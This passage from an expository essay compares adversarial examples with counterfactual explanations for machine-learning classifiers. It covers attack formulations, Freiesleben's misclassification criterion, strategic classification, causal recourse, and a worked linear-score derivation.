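| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

For ImageNet they tried only 100 of the 1,000 labels as targets, so the true gap between the easiest and hardest targets is probably wider. How much more an image must change to reach a chosen label depends heavily on the distance metric. On the same photographs, a random target requires a change one and a half times as large as the easiest target does under L∞, three times as large under L2 and more than eight times as large under L0.

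### The worst output within a fixed distance

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turn the problem round. They fix how far the input may move and look for the worst output within that distance:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss L(x + δ, y) is high when the network gives the true label y a low score. An untargeted search maximises this loss over the allowed perturbations δ, which pushes the input away from y but not towards any particular label. A targeted search minimises L(x + δ, t) over the same set, where t is the chosen target label.

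Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a one-step version in 2014, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and got very similar losses every time. They conjecture that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

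The result is usually not the nearest alternative, and it may not be an alternative. In the earlier example of scores on the line, if A is the true label, the loss rises steadily to the right. With ε = 4, the search moves from 2 to 6, which has the label C, although moving to 3 would have been enough to get a wrong label. With ε = 0.5, it ends at 2.5, where the label is still A.

### One untargeted search or many targeted ones

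If we know the nearest input for every possible target, we also know the nearest alternative. Write Dₜ for the distance from x to the nearest input with label t. Then

distance to the nearest alternative = the smallest Dₜ over all t ≠ f(x)

Every alternative has exactly one label, and that label is not f(x). The set of alternatives is therefore the union of the sets of inputs labelled t, for all t ≠ f(x), and the nearest alternative is the closest to x among the nearest inputs with each label t. On the line, D_B = 1 and D_C = 3, so the nearest alternative is at a distance of 1. If the untargeted condition is f(x') ≠ y, the same argument works with every t ≠ y.

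Carlini and Wagner use this to justify leaving out untargeted attacks, which they describe as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every label and keeping the closest result. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) covers both kinds with one definition, which requires f(x') ∈ T for a set T of acceptable labels. T contains one label in a targeted attack and all the wrong labels in an untargeted attack. Adding labels to T can't move the nearest adversarial example farther away, so a targeted attack never needs a smaller change to the input than an untargeted one. If there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same, because only one label is wrong.

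This holds for exact solutions, but real searches can miss them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the input is a single number and there are three possible labels. The original input has label 0. Moving far enough left, still within the limit, changes the label to 2. Moving right raises the score of label 1, but never enough to change the label. An untargeted search that follows whichever wrong label has the higher score goes right from half of the possible starting points and gets stuck. With two random starts, it succeeds 75% of the time. Running two targeted searches instead, one for label 1 and one for label 2, always succeeds.

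Gowal and colleagues then generated a million random linear classifiers of this kind. Where an adversarial example existed, the untargeted search found it 96.16% of the time with two starts, and the pair of targeted searches found it every time. They prove that one search per wrong label always finds the worst output if the scores are linear and the set of allowed inputs is convex. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and they construct cases that favour either method. In practice, targeting each label in turn worked well, and it reduced the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from the reported 46% to 44.03%.

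### Two meanings of "targeted counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a nearest alternative, so a "targeted counterfactual" for C might be a nearest alternative that happens to have the label C. It might also be the nearest input with the label C, whatever other alternatives lie closer. As conditions on x', the two readings are:

1. d(x', x) is minimal subject to f(x') ≠ f(x), and f(x') = C.
2. d(x', x) is minimal subject to f(x') = C.

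The only nearest alternative to x = 2 is 3, which has label B. So no targeted counterfactual for C exists under the first reading, while under the second, the targeted counterfactual is 5.

If the first reading has an answer, the second has the same one, because when no alternative is nearer than x', no input labelled C is nearer either. For example, the nearest alternative to x = 4.5 is 5, which is the answer under both readings. The two readings never differ when there are only two labels.

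The second reading is more useful, because an applicant who asks how to get a loan on premium terms is not helped by hearing that a standard loan was closer. It also matches D(x, l), which Szegedy and colleagues defined in 2013 as the nearest input to x with a chosen label l. The name "targeted counterfactual" is slightly misleading, since a targeted counterfactual in this sense need not be a counterfactual; for example, the number 5 is not a counterfactual for 2.

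A targeted adversarial example doesn't have this problem, because it only has to lie within ε of the original input. With ε = 4, an attacker who wants C can use 5.9 just as well as 5.

### What choosing the label costs

The distinction between untargeted and targeted adversarial examples matters less in practice if an attacker can get any chosen label with little more effort than it takes to cause a random mistake. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured this effort at different image sizes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures classified by which of ten generators made them. They shrank large originals to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of input values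 grew. For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs in four ways, one ordinary and three with a defence against attacks, for a total of 192 networks.

The attack changed each image in small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed. The researchers measured the mean squared error (the average of the squared changes to the pixel values) needed to change the label of 90% of the images. From the smallest size to the largest, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the generated ones.

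For each target label, they attacked every image that neither belonged to that class nor already had that label. They report the comparison for the most robust network at each size. The table gives the targeted error divided by the untargeted error, again for 90% success.

| Images | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Seeds | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
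| Food | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| Generated | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| Generated | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that choosing the target label increases the size of the change needed by a limited factor, which tends to shrink as images grow. "Limited" seems right. Their ratios compare squared changes, so in L2 distance an average target needs a change about 1.5 to 2 times as large as an untargeted attack does, and no pair of original and target labels proved unreachable. The shrinking is less clear, because the ratio falls fairly steadily for food images but ends higher than it began for generated ones. The researchers attribute this rise to numerical noise, since the changes at that image size are minute.

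The trend also depends on the choice of distance. Mean squared error is squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, which grows 39-fold from the smallest images to the largest. On the food photographs, the L2 distance rises from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the untargeted attack and from about 3.7 to 8.5 for the targeted one, even though the change per pixel shrinks. The gap between the two attacks also grows, from 1.7 to 3.2. Larger images are therefore easier to attack if what matters is how visible the change is at each pixel, but they would be harder to attack under a fixed L2 limit.

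The paper also has a theoretical argument for why targeting should become relatively cheap. Think of an image with n pixel values as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. If a region fills at least half of the cube, almost every point of the cube is close to it: the share lying farther away than ε is at most e^(−πε²). An untargeted attack on a label that fills less than half of the cube can use this directly, because the other labels together fill the rest. A single target label may fill much less than half. But if it fills at least a share V₀, then widening its region by about

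ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

in every direction is enough to cover half the cube, and the rest of the argument goes through as before. So choosing the label adds at most ε₀ to the distance that the argument guarantees. For 30 labels with equal shares, ε₀ is about 1.04, however many pixels there are. A fixed average change per pixel, meanwhile, corresponds to a distance that grows with √n. As images get larger, the extra 1.04 becomes negligible by comparison.

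The argument depends on the images of each class being spread fairly evenly through the cube, but measurements in the same paper show that they aren't. In all three datasets, each class fitted into a box whose share of the cube shrank at least exponentially as image size increased. With the measured values, the older untargeted bound on which the argument builds is uninformative, because it gives only a negative lower limit for the probability of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accept this and leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks explain their measurements.

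The assumption about V₀ looks doubtful too. They defend it by saying that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair share of the cube. But a random point of the cube is an image of static, and photographs occupy almost none of the cube, so a network's accuracy on photographs is little evidence of how it labels static. A network that gave nearly all static the same label would leave the other labels with almost no volume, and ε₀ could then grow with the size of the image.

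## The view that misclassification and nearness separate the two

An attacker may want a model to give an input a particular label t, and an engineer may want to know why the input did not get that label. Both search for an altered input that does get it. Freiesleben argues that the engineer needs the nearest such input, whether or not t is the correct label for it, while the attacker can use a more distant one as long as t is the wrong label for it.

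### The two definitions side by side

| | Targeted counterfactual | Targeted adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | f(x') = t, where t ≠ f(x) | f(x') = t, where t ≠ f(x) |
| Distance | no input labelled t is nearer to x | d(x', x) < ε |
| True label | no condition | y(x') exists and differs from t |
| Depends on the choice of | t and d | t, d and ε |

Adversarial examples and counterfactuals share only the condition on the output, and neither class contains the other. Take the bank that accepts an applicant when s + 2p ≥ 10, although she is creditworthy when s ≥ 9. An applicant with €9,500 and no pets scores 9.5, so the bank wrongly rejects her. If pets come in whole numbers and one pet adds as much distance as €1,000, the nearest accepted input is (10, 0), at a distance of 0.5. An applicant with €10,000 is creditworthy, so the bank would be right to accept her, and this counterfactual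 is therefore not adversarial.

The same applicant also has an adversarial example that is not a counterfactual. At (8.5, 1), she would have €1,000 less and one pet. Her score would be 10.5, so the bank would accept her when it should reject her. This point is at distance 2, well within an ε of 4.5 but four times as far away as (10, 0). Some inputs are both adversarial examples and counterfactuals, as (6, 2) was for the applicant with €6,000 and one pet.

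The classes also differ when the bank classifies the original correctly. An applicant with €8,900 and no pets is rightly rejected. If a pet counts as €1,000 in the distance, her counterfactual is (8.9, 1), which the bank misclassifies. The same is true of every applicant whom the bank rightly rejects, because a pet adds two points to the score and only one to the distance. If a pet counts as €2,000 instead, the first applicant's nearest accepted input is (10, 0), which the bank classifies correctly.

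A counterfactual can also fail to be adversarial because it is too far away. In the earlier example with three labels on a line, the targeted counterfactual for C is misclassified, but with ε = 2 it is too distant to be adversarial.

### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben's main argument against treating counterfactuals and adversarial examples as one kind of object is a thought experiment about a digit classifier that gives the true label to every image that has one. For an image of a 3, the nearest image with a different label might be a 9 that looks much like the 3. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals, but it has no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. If the two terms meant the same thing, no classifier could have one without the other.

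The argument is about what the definitions allow, so it doesn't matter that nobody has built such a classifier. The same search finds both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but that doesn't make them the same. Freiesleben compares them to the peaks and troughs of a curve, which both turn up in a search for points where the slope is zero. The argument allows an input to be both counterfactual and adversarial, which he accepts.

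His example of the 9 that resembles a 3 is probably too simple. Experts would dispute or refuse to label some images between clear 3s and clear 9s, and a perfect classifier can label those images any way. Its boundary has to run somewhere among them, so the nearest alternative to a 3 may well have no true label. An engineer might find that counterfactual unhelpful or even alarming, but it would not be misclassified, so the argument still holds.

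To resist it, an opponent must deny that adversarial examples have to be misclassified. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, do without this premise in their formal definition, which covers both objects:

minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') = y' ≠ y

Here y is the class the network predicts for x, and y' is the target. The formula contains no true label, so the 9 counts as an adversarial example to the 3 even though the network classifies it correctly. Someone who starts from this formula would think Freiesleben assumes the point in dispute.

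He does give a separate reason for the premise. He says nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, because it offers no way to attack the system. Browne and Swift seem to share that intuition, since they introduce adversarial examples by saying that the changes make the network "entirely and confidently misclassify". They could say that misclassification is typical of adversarial examples but not part of the definition, but then their formula covers many inputs that their own description does not. An opponent could also keep misclassification but define it as a mismatch between the new output and the original input's true label, in which case even a perfect classifier can be attacked.

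Browne and Swift also claim that when a network's output decides something, as with loans or bail, there is "no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". If so, a bank's classifier could never misclassify an applicant, and lending would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. That would give Freiesleben a real case to add to his imaginary one, but he would have to give up his own example about pets. The claim looks too strong for loans, though, because the people a bank accepts go on to repay or default regardless of what the classifier predicted.

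### Why misclassification ranks above nearness

Freiesleben calls nearness the minor difference. In a counterfactual, nearness keeps irrelevant changes out of the explanation. Suppose a model that ignores gender rejects a woman's loan application but would accept it if she had €1,000 more. It would also accept the application if she had €1,000 more and were a man, but presenting that alternative would make gender look like part of the reason for her rejection. Nearness matters less to an attacker, who may prefer an input farther past the decision boundary because it is more likely to fool other models too.

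He ranks the two conditions by relaxing each in turn. An alternative that is close but not the closest may still explain something, but he says a correctly classified input is no longer an attack.

Yet nearness keeps either class from containing the other. If a counterfactual only had to be near enough, every adversarial example would be a counterfactual with a wrong label. Freiesleben notices that misclassification alone suggests this conclusion, and uses nearness to avoid it. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) instead defines an adversarial example as a counterfactual example whose new prediction is incorrect, so both require a minimal change. By that definition, the applicant with €9,500 has no adversarial examples for acceptance, because the bank classifies her nearest accepted input correctly. The bank would still wrongly lend to her at (8.5, 1), and it seems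 strange that the existence of (10, 0) should stop this from being an adversarial example. Freiesleben's looser condition on distance handles the case better.

His standard for definitions supports his ranking better than the reason he gives. He rejects proposals that separate the two objects by their users' aims, because he thinks a definitional difference should be "universal, objective, and independent of the agent's intentions". But he lets the attacker choose ε, so his distance condition depends on what the attacker wants. Misclassification comes closer to meeting the standard, because once someone has decided what the true labels are, the bank is wrong about (8.5, 1) whether or not anyone wants to exploit the error.

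### Why the same search behaves differently on images and tables

The usual search in both fields trades off the distance from x against the distance between the output and the target, and does not use the true label. If misclassification is what makes an attack, it is puzzling that attackers succeed with this search. Freiesleben therefore says that attacks on images achieve misclassification more or less by accident, and he tries to explain why this happens so often.

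An image classifier is reliable on its training images and on images very similar to them. These images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and those of different classes lie far apart. So if an input is close to a given image of a 3 but the classifier gives it another label, it is unlikely to be near any training image with that label. The classifier is extrapolating there, and its answer is probably wrong. Freiesleben thinks the dangerous inputs of this kind are mostly realistic images missing from the training data, since meaningless ones tend to be farther away.

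The usual distances add to the problem because they ignore how neighbouring pixels depend on each other. He leaves open, as a question for experiments, whether a better distance would yield fewer adversarial examples, but he doubts it. Many adversarial images look almost identical to their originals, so any sensible distance would also count them as close. He suspects that the networks have not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

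For tables he gives several reasons why the result is often correctly classified:

- The models tend to extrapolate better, partly because engineers can build background knowledge into them.
- The features depend on each other in simpler ways, and a distance that favours changing only a few of them often leaves those dependencies intact.
- Many methods for finding counterfactuals also require the result to stay close to real data.

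Some evidence supports this. Leemann and colleagues ran attack methods on four tables, including credit and law school data, and often got changes that a simulated panel of experts would also accept. Altmeyer and colleagues report a suggestive result for images. They trained a digit network so that its counterfactuals would look more like real digits, then searched for new ones with the top and bottom rows of pixels held fixed. The changes needed were about 35% larger than for an ordinary network, which they attribute partly to the ordinary network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks that make only small changes. But the changes needed were also 18% larger on a table of credit card customers, and they think greater plausibility was probably the reason there too.

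Freiesleben's account fails on tabular data in the example of the bank that counts pets. When a pet counts for €1,000, every applicant the bank rightly rejects has only misclassified counterfactuals. Preferring sparse changes does not help, since adding one pet changes a single feature, just as adding savings does. The problem depends on whether the classifier rewards an irrelevant feature that is easy to change, which can happen with tabular data.

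### A false declaration of savings

In Freiesleben's example, the attacker lies to the bank about pets. Freiesleben doesn't discuss lies about savings, but his definitions give an awkward result for them. The applicant with €6,000 and one pet who claims to have €9,000 deceives the bank, but the vector she submits, (9, 1), is correctly classified and so is not adversarial.

He says the lie about pets is a trick because pets are only spuriously correlated with repayment and because none of the applicant's properties has changed. Only the second reason applies to the lie about savings, and his definition of an adversarial example doesn't include it.

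The case also shows a weakness in his account of the perfect classifier, which he says "cannot be fooled by a modified image because it is always correct". Suppose the bank accepts exactly the vectors with s ≥ 9, and so gives every vector its true label. By the definitions there are then no adversarial examples, so the formal argument stands, but the classifier can still be fooled, because it accepts the false declaration. An image usually contains what an expert needs to label it, whereas a form contains only what the applicant chose to write. Under this rule (9, 1) is even her counterfactual, so she could use an accurate explanation of her rejection to choose what to falsify.

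#### Does the distinction between levels help?

The lie changes a number on the form but not the money itself, so in Freiesleben's terms it operates at the model level and not at the real-world level. That describes well what went wrong, but it doesn't change the verdict. The levels are used to sort things that are already counterfactual explanations or adversarial examples, and the test for misclassification still depends only on the vector.

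His definition of the real-world level also suits explanations better than attacks. Taken literally, it requires an attack at that level to change the outcome that the bank is trying to predict, but an applicant who really became more likely to repay would not be attacking the bank. The example of the printed digit suggests that he instead means an attack that still works after the printer and camera have altered the image. In that sense, the lie about savings succeeds in the real world because the bank pays out.

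He could accept this conclusion. The classifier handled the information it received correctly, and retraining it would not help. A bank can stop the lie about pets by no longer counting them, but to stop the lie about savings it has to ask for a bank statement. On this view, "adversarial example" refers to faults in classifiers, and fraud is a wider category.

Separating the two by misclassification and nearness is reasonable, but not everyone who studies adversarial attacks does so. In *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018) describe customers who lie about their salary or age to get credit insurance. The paper treats every submitted form as a potential adversarial example, generated from a true form that the insurer never sees. In one illustration, changing an applicant's age from 47 to 46 got the application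 accepted. The researchers can't check the true label, because any default lies in the future. They therefore look for the features that most affect the decision near the submitted form and suggest asking for proof of those.

#### Judging the person by her original features

Another way to count the lie as an error is to compare the bank's decision with the true label of the applicant's original features. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, do this in a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier f, and a "Contestant", who may change x to Δ(x) at a cost. The Jury's score is the probability that

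h(x) = f(Δ(x))

where h gives the true label. Their motivating example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which leads parents to fill an attic with unread ones. Acceptance is worth 2 more to the Contestant than rejection, so someone whom f rejects moves to the cheapest accepted input if it costs less than 2, and otherwise stays put. With cost as the distance, that input is a targeted counterfactual. The Jury therefore loses points when people use counterfactuals to get a label that their original features did not deserve.

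*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) uses a similar test for fraud detection. An attack succeeds if the detector caught the original transaction, which was a real fraud, but accepts the altered version as legitimate. The test does not use the altered transaction's own label.

This test catches the applicant who lies, but it also counts accepting an applicant who really saves another €3,000 as a mistake, even though she has earned her new label. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the assumption that changing a person's features leaves their label unchanged, and judges people by their changed features instead. If this is applied to the numbers on the form, it treats the saver fairly but no longer catches the liar.

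| From (6, 1) to (9, 1) | Saves €3,000 | Only claims to |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision about the person | accept | reject |
| Bank's acceptance, judged by the label of (6, 1) | counted as wrong | counted as wrong |
| Bank's acceptance, judged by the label of (9, 1) | counted as right | counted as right |

Both tests treat the two women alike, because both look only at vectors.

#### Asking what the change did

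We can't tell them apart without knowing what happened outside the form. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes *gaming*, which changes the prediction but not the actual outcome, from *improvement*, which makes the outcome better. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) applies this distinction to advice for rejected applicants. In its example, minivans are in fewer accidents because defensive drivers tend to buy them, so an insurer's model predicts a lower risk for people who own one. Buying a minivan lowers a driver's predicted risk without making her drive any better.

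To remedy this, they recommend an action only if it improves both the prediction and the outcome. They start from a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. From a person's data they infer the hidden factors, such as how defensively she drives. Then they put the action into the equations and recompute everything that depends on it, including the outcome.

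This can handle the lie about savings if the model has separate variables for declared and actual savings. Writing "9" on the form changes the declared savings but leaves the actual savings at 6, so it improves the prediction without improving the chance of repayment. At the end of his paper, Freiesleben makes the related suggestion that adversarials might be small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly affect the prediction. His suggestion would also cover this lie if the two variables were separate, because actual savings are causally relevant to repayment and declared savings are not.

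The problem can arise even when people are honest. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) gives an example in which a model predicts people's Covid risk from their vaccination status and symptoms, and rejected people gain acceptance by treating their symptoms. Their symptoms change and they report everything truthfully, but their risk stays the same. The model's accuracy for these people falls from about 95% to about 5%. After retraining on data from before and after people treated their symptoms, the model rejects everyone who is unvaccinated, with or without symptoms, so treating symptoms no longer works.

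König and colleagues would still give full explanations, including gameable features, to anyone who wants to audit or contest a decision. They apply the restriction only to advice on what to do next. It requires a complete causal model and an outcome that the features determine perfectly, which they acknowledge are strong assumptions. It also applies to the action rather than the input, since the vector (9, 1) is the same whether the applicant saved the money or made up the figure.

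## The view that the two are formally the same and differ only in use

Distinguishing the saver from the liar required facts that no input vector contains. One response is to leave such facts out of the mathematical definitions. On this view, counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same kind of vector, and the two names describe how people use it.

### One formula in both fields

The main support for the view is a formula that Freiesleben, who rejects the view, puts at the start of his own paper:

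minimise d(x, x') + λ · d'(f(x'), t)

The first term is the distance from the original input. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for missing the desired output t. If λ is small, the best solution stays near x and misses the target, so a search raises λ until the output is close enough to t. In practice, searches compute the penalty from the classifier's scores, because a small change to the input usually shifts a score a little but leaves the label unchanged.

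Attacks and explanations fill in the two terms differently.

| Search | Purpose | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | attack | L2 | the network's loss for the chosen label |
| Carlini and Wagner | attack | L0, L2 or L∞ | how far the chosen label's score trails the highest other score |
| Wachter and colleagues | explanation | L1, scaled by each feature's spread | squared gap between the score and its target |

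Altmeyer and colleagues still describe the search for counterfactuals this way in 2026, but replace the distance with a more general term. After comparing several algorithms from each field, Leemann and colleagues conclude that a precise distinction between the two cannot be derived from how the methods work.

None of these formulas contains the true label of x', which gives the view a fair argument against Freiesleben's definition. If a definition should describe what people in both fields compute, it needs only a distance and an output. It would then apply to every input, including inputs whose label experts dispute or that have no label. Under Freiesleben's definition, someone who runs an attack doesn't know whether it has produced an adversarial example until somebody labels the result.

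### Distances and impossible worlds

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues called DeepFool's definition of an attack, the smallest change to an image that changes its label, "a counterfactual by a different name". They argued that, with the right distance measure, finding this change is the same as finding the closest possible world in which the label is different. They welcomed this because it meant that fast methods for computing counterfactuals already existed, even for very large networks. But they thought existing attacks fell short as explanations in two ways.

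They first objected to the distances, which mostly favour small changes to many features. For example, suppose a bank computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b from two features and accepts anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant scores −10, so to reach 0 she needs changes δ₁ and δ₂ with 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 10.

| Distance | Smallest change (δ₁, δ₂) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| L2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |
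| L∞ | (1.43, 1.43) | 1.43 |

Using L1 changes one feature, so the explanation mentions only that feature. Using either of the other two distances changes both features, and in a 784-pixel image it would usually change nearly every pixel.

Browne and Swift accept that people find sparse explanations easier to use, but they deny that sparsity distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. They cite Su and colleagues, who made a network misclassify most of the images they tried by changing a single pixel in each. Such a change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, yet it explains nothing. Freiesleben agrees, noting that both fields have used L0 and L1 distances. He thinks the best distance depends on what the user wants, so a definition can't specify one.

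Wachter and colleagues also objected that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". They hold that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness. They therefore wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers. Browne and Swift reply that adversarial images have fooled networks even when printed and photographed with poor cameras. They also find it odd to call a manipulated image impossible, since people manipulate images all the time.

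Wachter and colleagues' own experiment further weakens their second objection. Their law school data code race as 0 or 1, but the plain L2 search at first returned a race of −1 for the student with a grade average of 2.7. Capping values to a sensible range, as attack researchers often do, would still have allowed a race of 0.3. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. This second attempt produced the impossible grade average of 8.4. So a search for explanations can also end in an impossible world. They dealt with this by restricting the inputs and rescaling the distance, and did not change the rest of the objective.

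### Whether the features mean anything to people

Distance and realism may not explain why the same formula gives results that people find informative in one case and baffling in another. Browne and Swift call this gap the "explanatory divide" and trace it to the features. A loan model uses income and age, which the applicant understands. An image classifier uses the brightness of single pixels, and knowing how red one pixel was doesn't help anyone understand why the network classified an image as a building. The same formula applies to both models because each takes a list of numbers as input.

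On this view, an explanation doesn't have to justify the decision. If a counterfactual shows that a hiring system would have accepted a rejected candidate had they been of another race, it explains the rejection and also gives a reason to overturn it.

Browne and Swift conclude that making image classifiers explainable requires meaningful features inside the network, not better search methods. They imagine explaining that a picture would have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. When they wrote in 2020, the evidence that networks contain such features was mixed. Researchers had found one neuron that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but another that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

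Freiesleben gives two replies. One is that if counterfactuals and adversarial examples differed only in what their features mean, people who attack models of tabular data would have borrowed existing methods for finding counterfactuals. Instead, Ballet and colleagues developed a new method. This is weak evidence, because they mainly changed the weight on each feature in the distance, and the formula doesn't specify which distance to use.

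His better reply is that some researchers have produced counterfactuals for images that seem meaningful without extracting any concepts from the network. Poyiadzi and colleagues, for example, look for a path through existing training examples and present the one at its end. The individual pixels in that example are no more meaningful than those in an attack. Browne and Swift could answer that a person supplies the meaning by looking at the whole image, but then the classifier's input features don't need to be meaningful after all.

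The example of the bank that counts pets raises a further difficulty. "One more pet" is clear, so it should count as an explanation for the same reason that the hiring example does, but an applicant could also use it to exploit the bank. Meaningful features separate changes that people can put into words from those they can't, and attacks can use either kind. The two objects may still be formally the same, but the example suggests that Browne and Swift have explained why some counterfactuals are useless to people rather than what makes something an attack.

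### Explaining and deceiving

Other researchers distinguish the two by people's aims. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, describe adversarial examples as designed to flip a decision rather than explain it, whereas a counterfactual tells people what would have to change. Freiesleben calls this a solid observation about presentation, and says that if the two differed only in presentation, he would agree that the vectors are the same objects under two names. But he thinks they also differ in whether they must be misclassified and, less importantly, in how close they must be to the original.

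An aim can enter the formula through feature weights, as in the experiments by Mc Grath and colleagues. They used Wachter and colleagues' objective to explain decisions on 5,000 applications for home-equity credit, each with 22 features. Because explanations that change many features are hard to follow, they weighted the features in the distance to favour changes to those that best separate accepted from rejected applications. For a logistic regression model, which computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability, the average number of changed features fell from 4.86 to 3.95. For a model built from many decision trees, it barely changed, from 1.5 to 1.49. Ballet and colleagues, who wanted to deceive an expert, set the weights to discourage changes to the features that best separate the classes.

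Mc Grath and colleagues also gave explanations to people whose loan applications had succeeded, showing how far an applicant's figures could worsen before the model rejected her. Attack researchers use the same kind of distance to measure how robust a classifier is around an input. The larger the applicant's margin, the more an attacker would have to change her figures to reverse the decision.

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, say outright that the two terms are "not interchangeable", although the optimisation problems are similar. An attacker usually wants a change that nobody notices, and often wants the classifier to be very confident in its mistake. An explanation should change few features, by amounts that people can see. Verma and colleagues write the full list of wishes for a counterfactual into the objective:

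minimise λ(f(x') − t)² + d(x, x') + g(x' − x) + l(x'; X), with x' in A

Here g penalizes changing many features, l penalizes straying from the training data X, and A contains the inputs the person could reach. They say attackers rarely care about realistic data or feasible actions, and they mention single-pixel attacks as an exception to the contrast between sparse and invisible changes.

In 2020, however, most methods for finding counterfactuals didn't build in these aims either. Of the 29 methods in Verma and colleagues' own table, only 11 kept the result close to real data, 10 took into account which features a person can change, and 3 respected causal relations between features. Wachter and colleagues' method did none of these. None of the 39 papers in the review tested its explanations on users. Meanwhile, Zhao and colleagues had published an adversarial attack in 2018 that searches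 only among realistic inputs. The aims are therefore a poor guide to which field a method comes from, though they may describe what researchers in each field want.

Freiesleben replies that aims belong to people and can change while the vector stays the same. An applicant might ask for an explanation to learn how to deceive the bank, and would want a change the bank can't detect. An attacker might want a realistic input because it attracts less attention. When their aims coincide, the best counterfactual and the best adversarial example may be the same vector. He concludes that the two can't be defined by aims.

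Someone who sees no formal difference can accept all of this. Many useful words depend on purpose. A weed, for example, is a plant that somebody doesn't want, and gardeners don't need a botanical definition. "Adversarial example" could be a similar term, and if it is, looking for a mathematical difference is a mistake. Freiesleben needs a reason to think that the term also refers to something in the classifier, and he proposes misclassification.

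The issue remains unsettled. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) treats human understandability as the crucial difference between solutions to the same minimisation problem, which is close to the position of Mc Grath and colleagues. But it also defines counterfactual and adversarial examples separately, in terms of probability, so on its account they differ in more than use.

### Three searches that take the same step

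Similar formulas don't guarantee similar answers, since the distances and penalties differ. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the answers coincide. They assume a linear score

f(x) = w · x + b

with one label for negative scores and another for positive ones. In the example above, w = (3, 4) and f(x) = −10.

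They write Wachter and colleagues' search with L2 distance and with the weight λ on the distance instead of the penalty:

minimise (f(x') − s)² + λ‖x' − x‖₂²

where s is the target score. Let δ = x' − x be the step and let m = s − f(x) be the amount by which the score has to rise. Since f(x') = f(x) + w · δ, the problem becomes

minimise (w · δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖₂²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to δ is zero, which gives

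λδ = (m − w · δ)w

The right-hand side is a number times w, so the step points along w and we can write δ = kw. Substituting this gives λk = m − k‖w‖₂², and therefore

δ = m w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

As λ goes to zero, the step approaches m w/‖w‖₂². With the target on the boundary, s = 0 and m = −f(x), so the limit is

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

In the example, ‖w‖₂² = 9 + 16 = 25 and m = 10.

| λ | Step | Length | New score |
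|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | −5.00 |
| 5 | (1.00, 1.33) | 1.67 | −1.67 |
| 1 | (1.15, 1.54) | 1.92 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | (1.20, 1.59) | 1.99 | −0.04 |
| limit as λ → 0 | (1.20, 1.60) | 2.00 | 0 |

For any positive λ, the search stops short of the boundary, which it reaches only in the limit. A step of length r can raise the score by at most ‖w‖₂r = 5r, and the applicant needs to gain 10, so no step shorter than 2 would reach the boundary. If the bank accepts a score of exactly 0, the limit point is her counterfactual under L2 distance.

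DeepFool's formula for a linear score is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², so DeepFool takes the step (1.2, 1.6) straight away.

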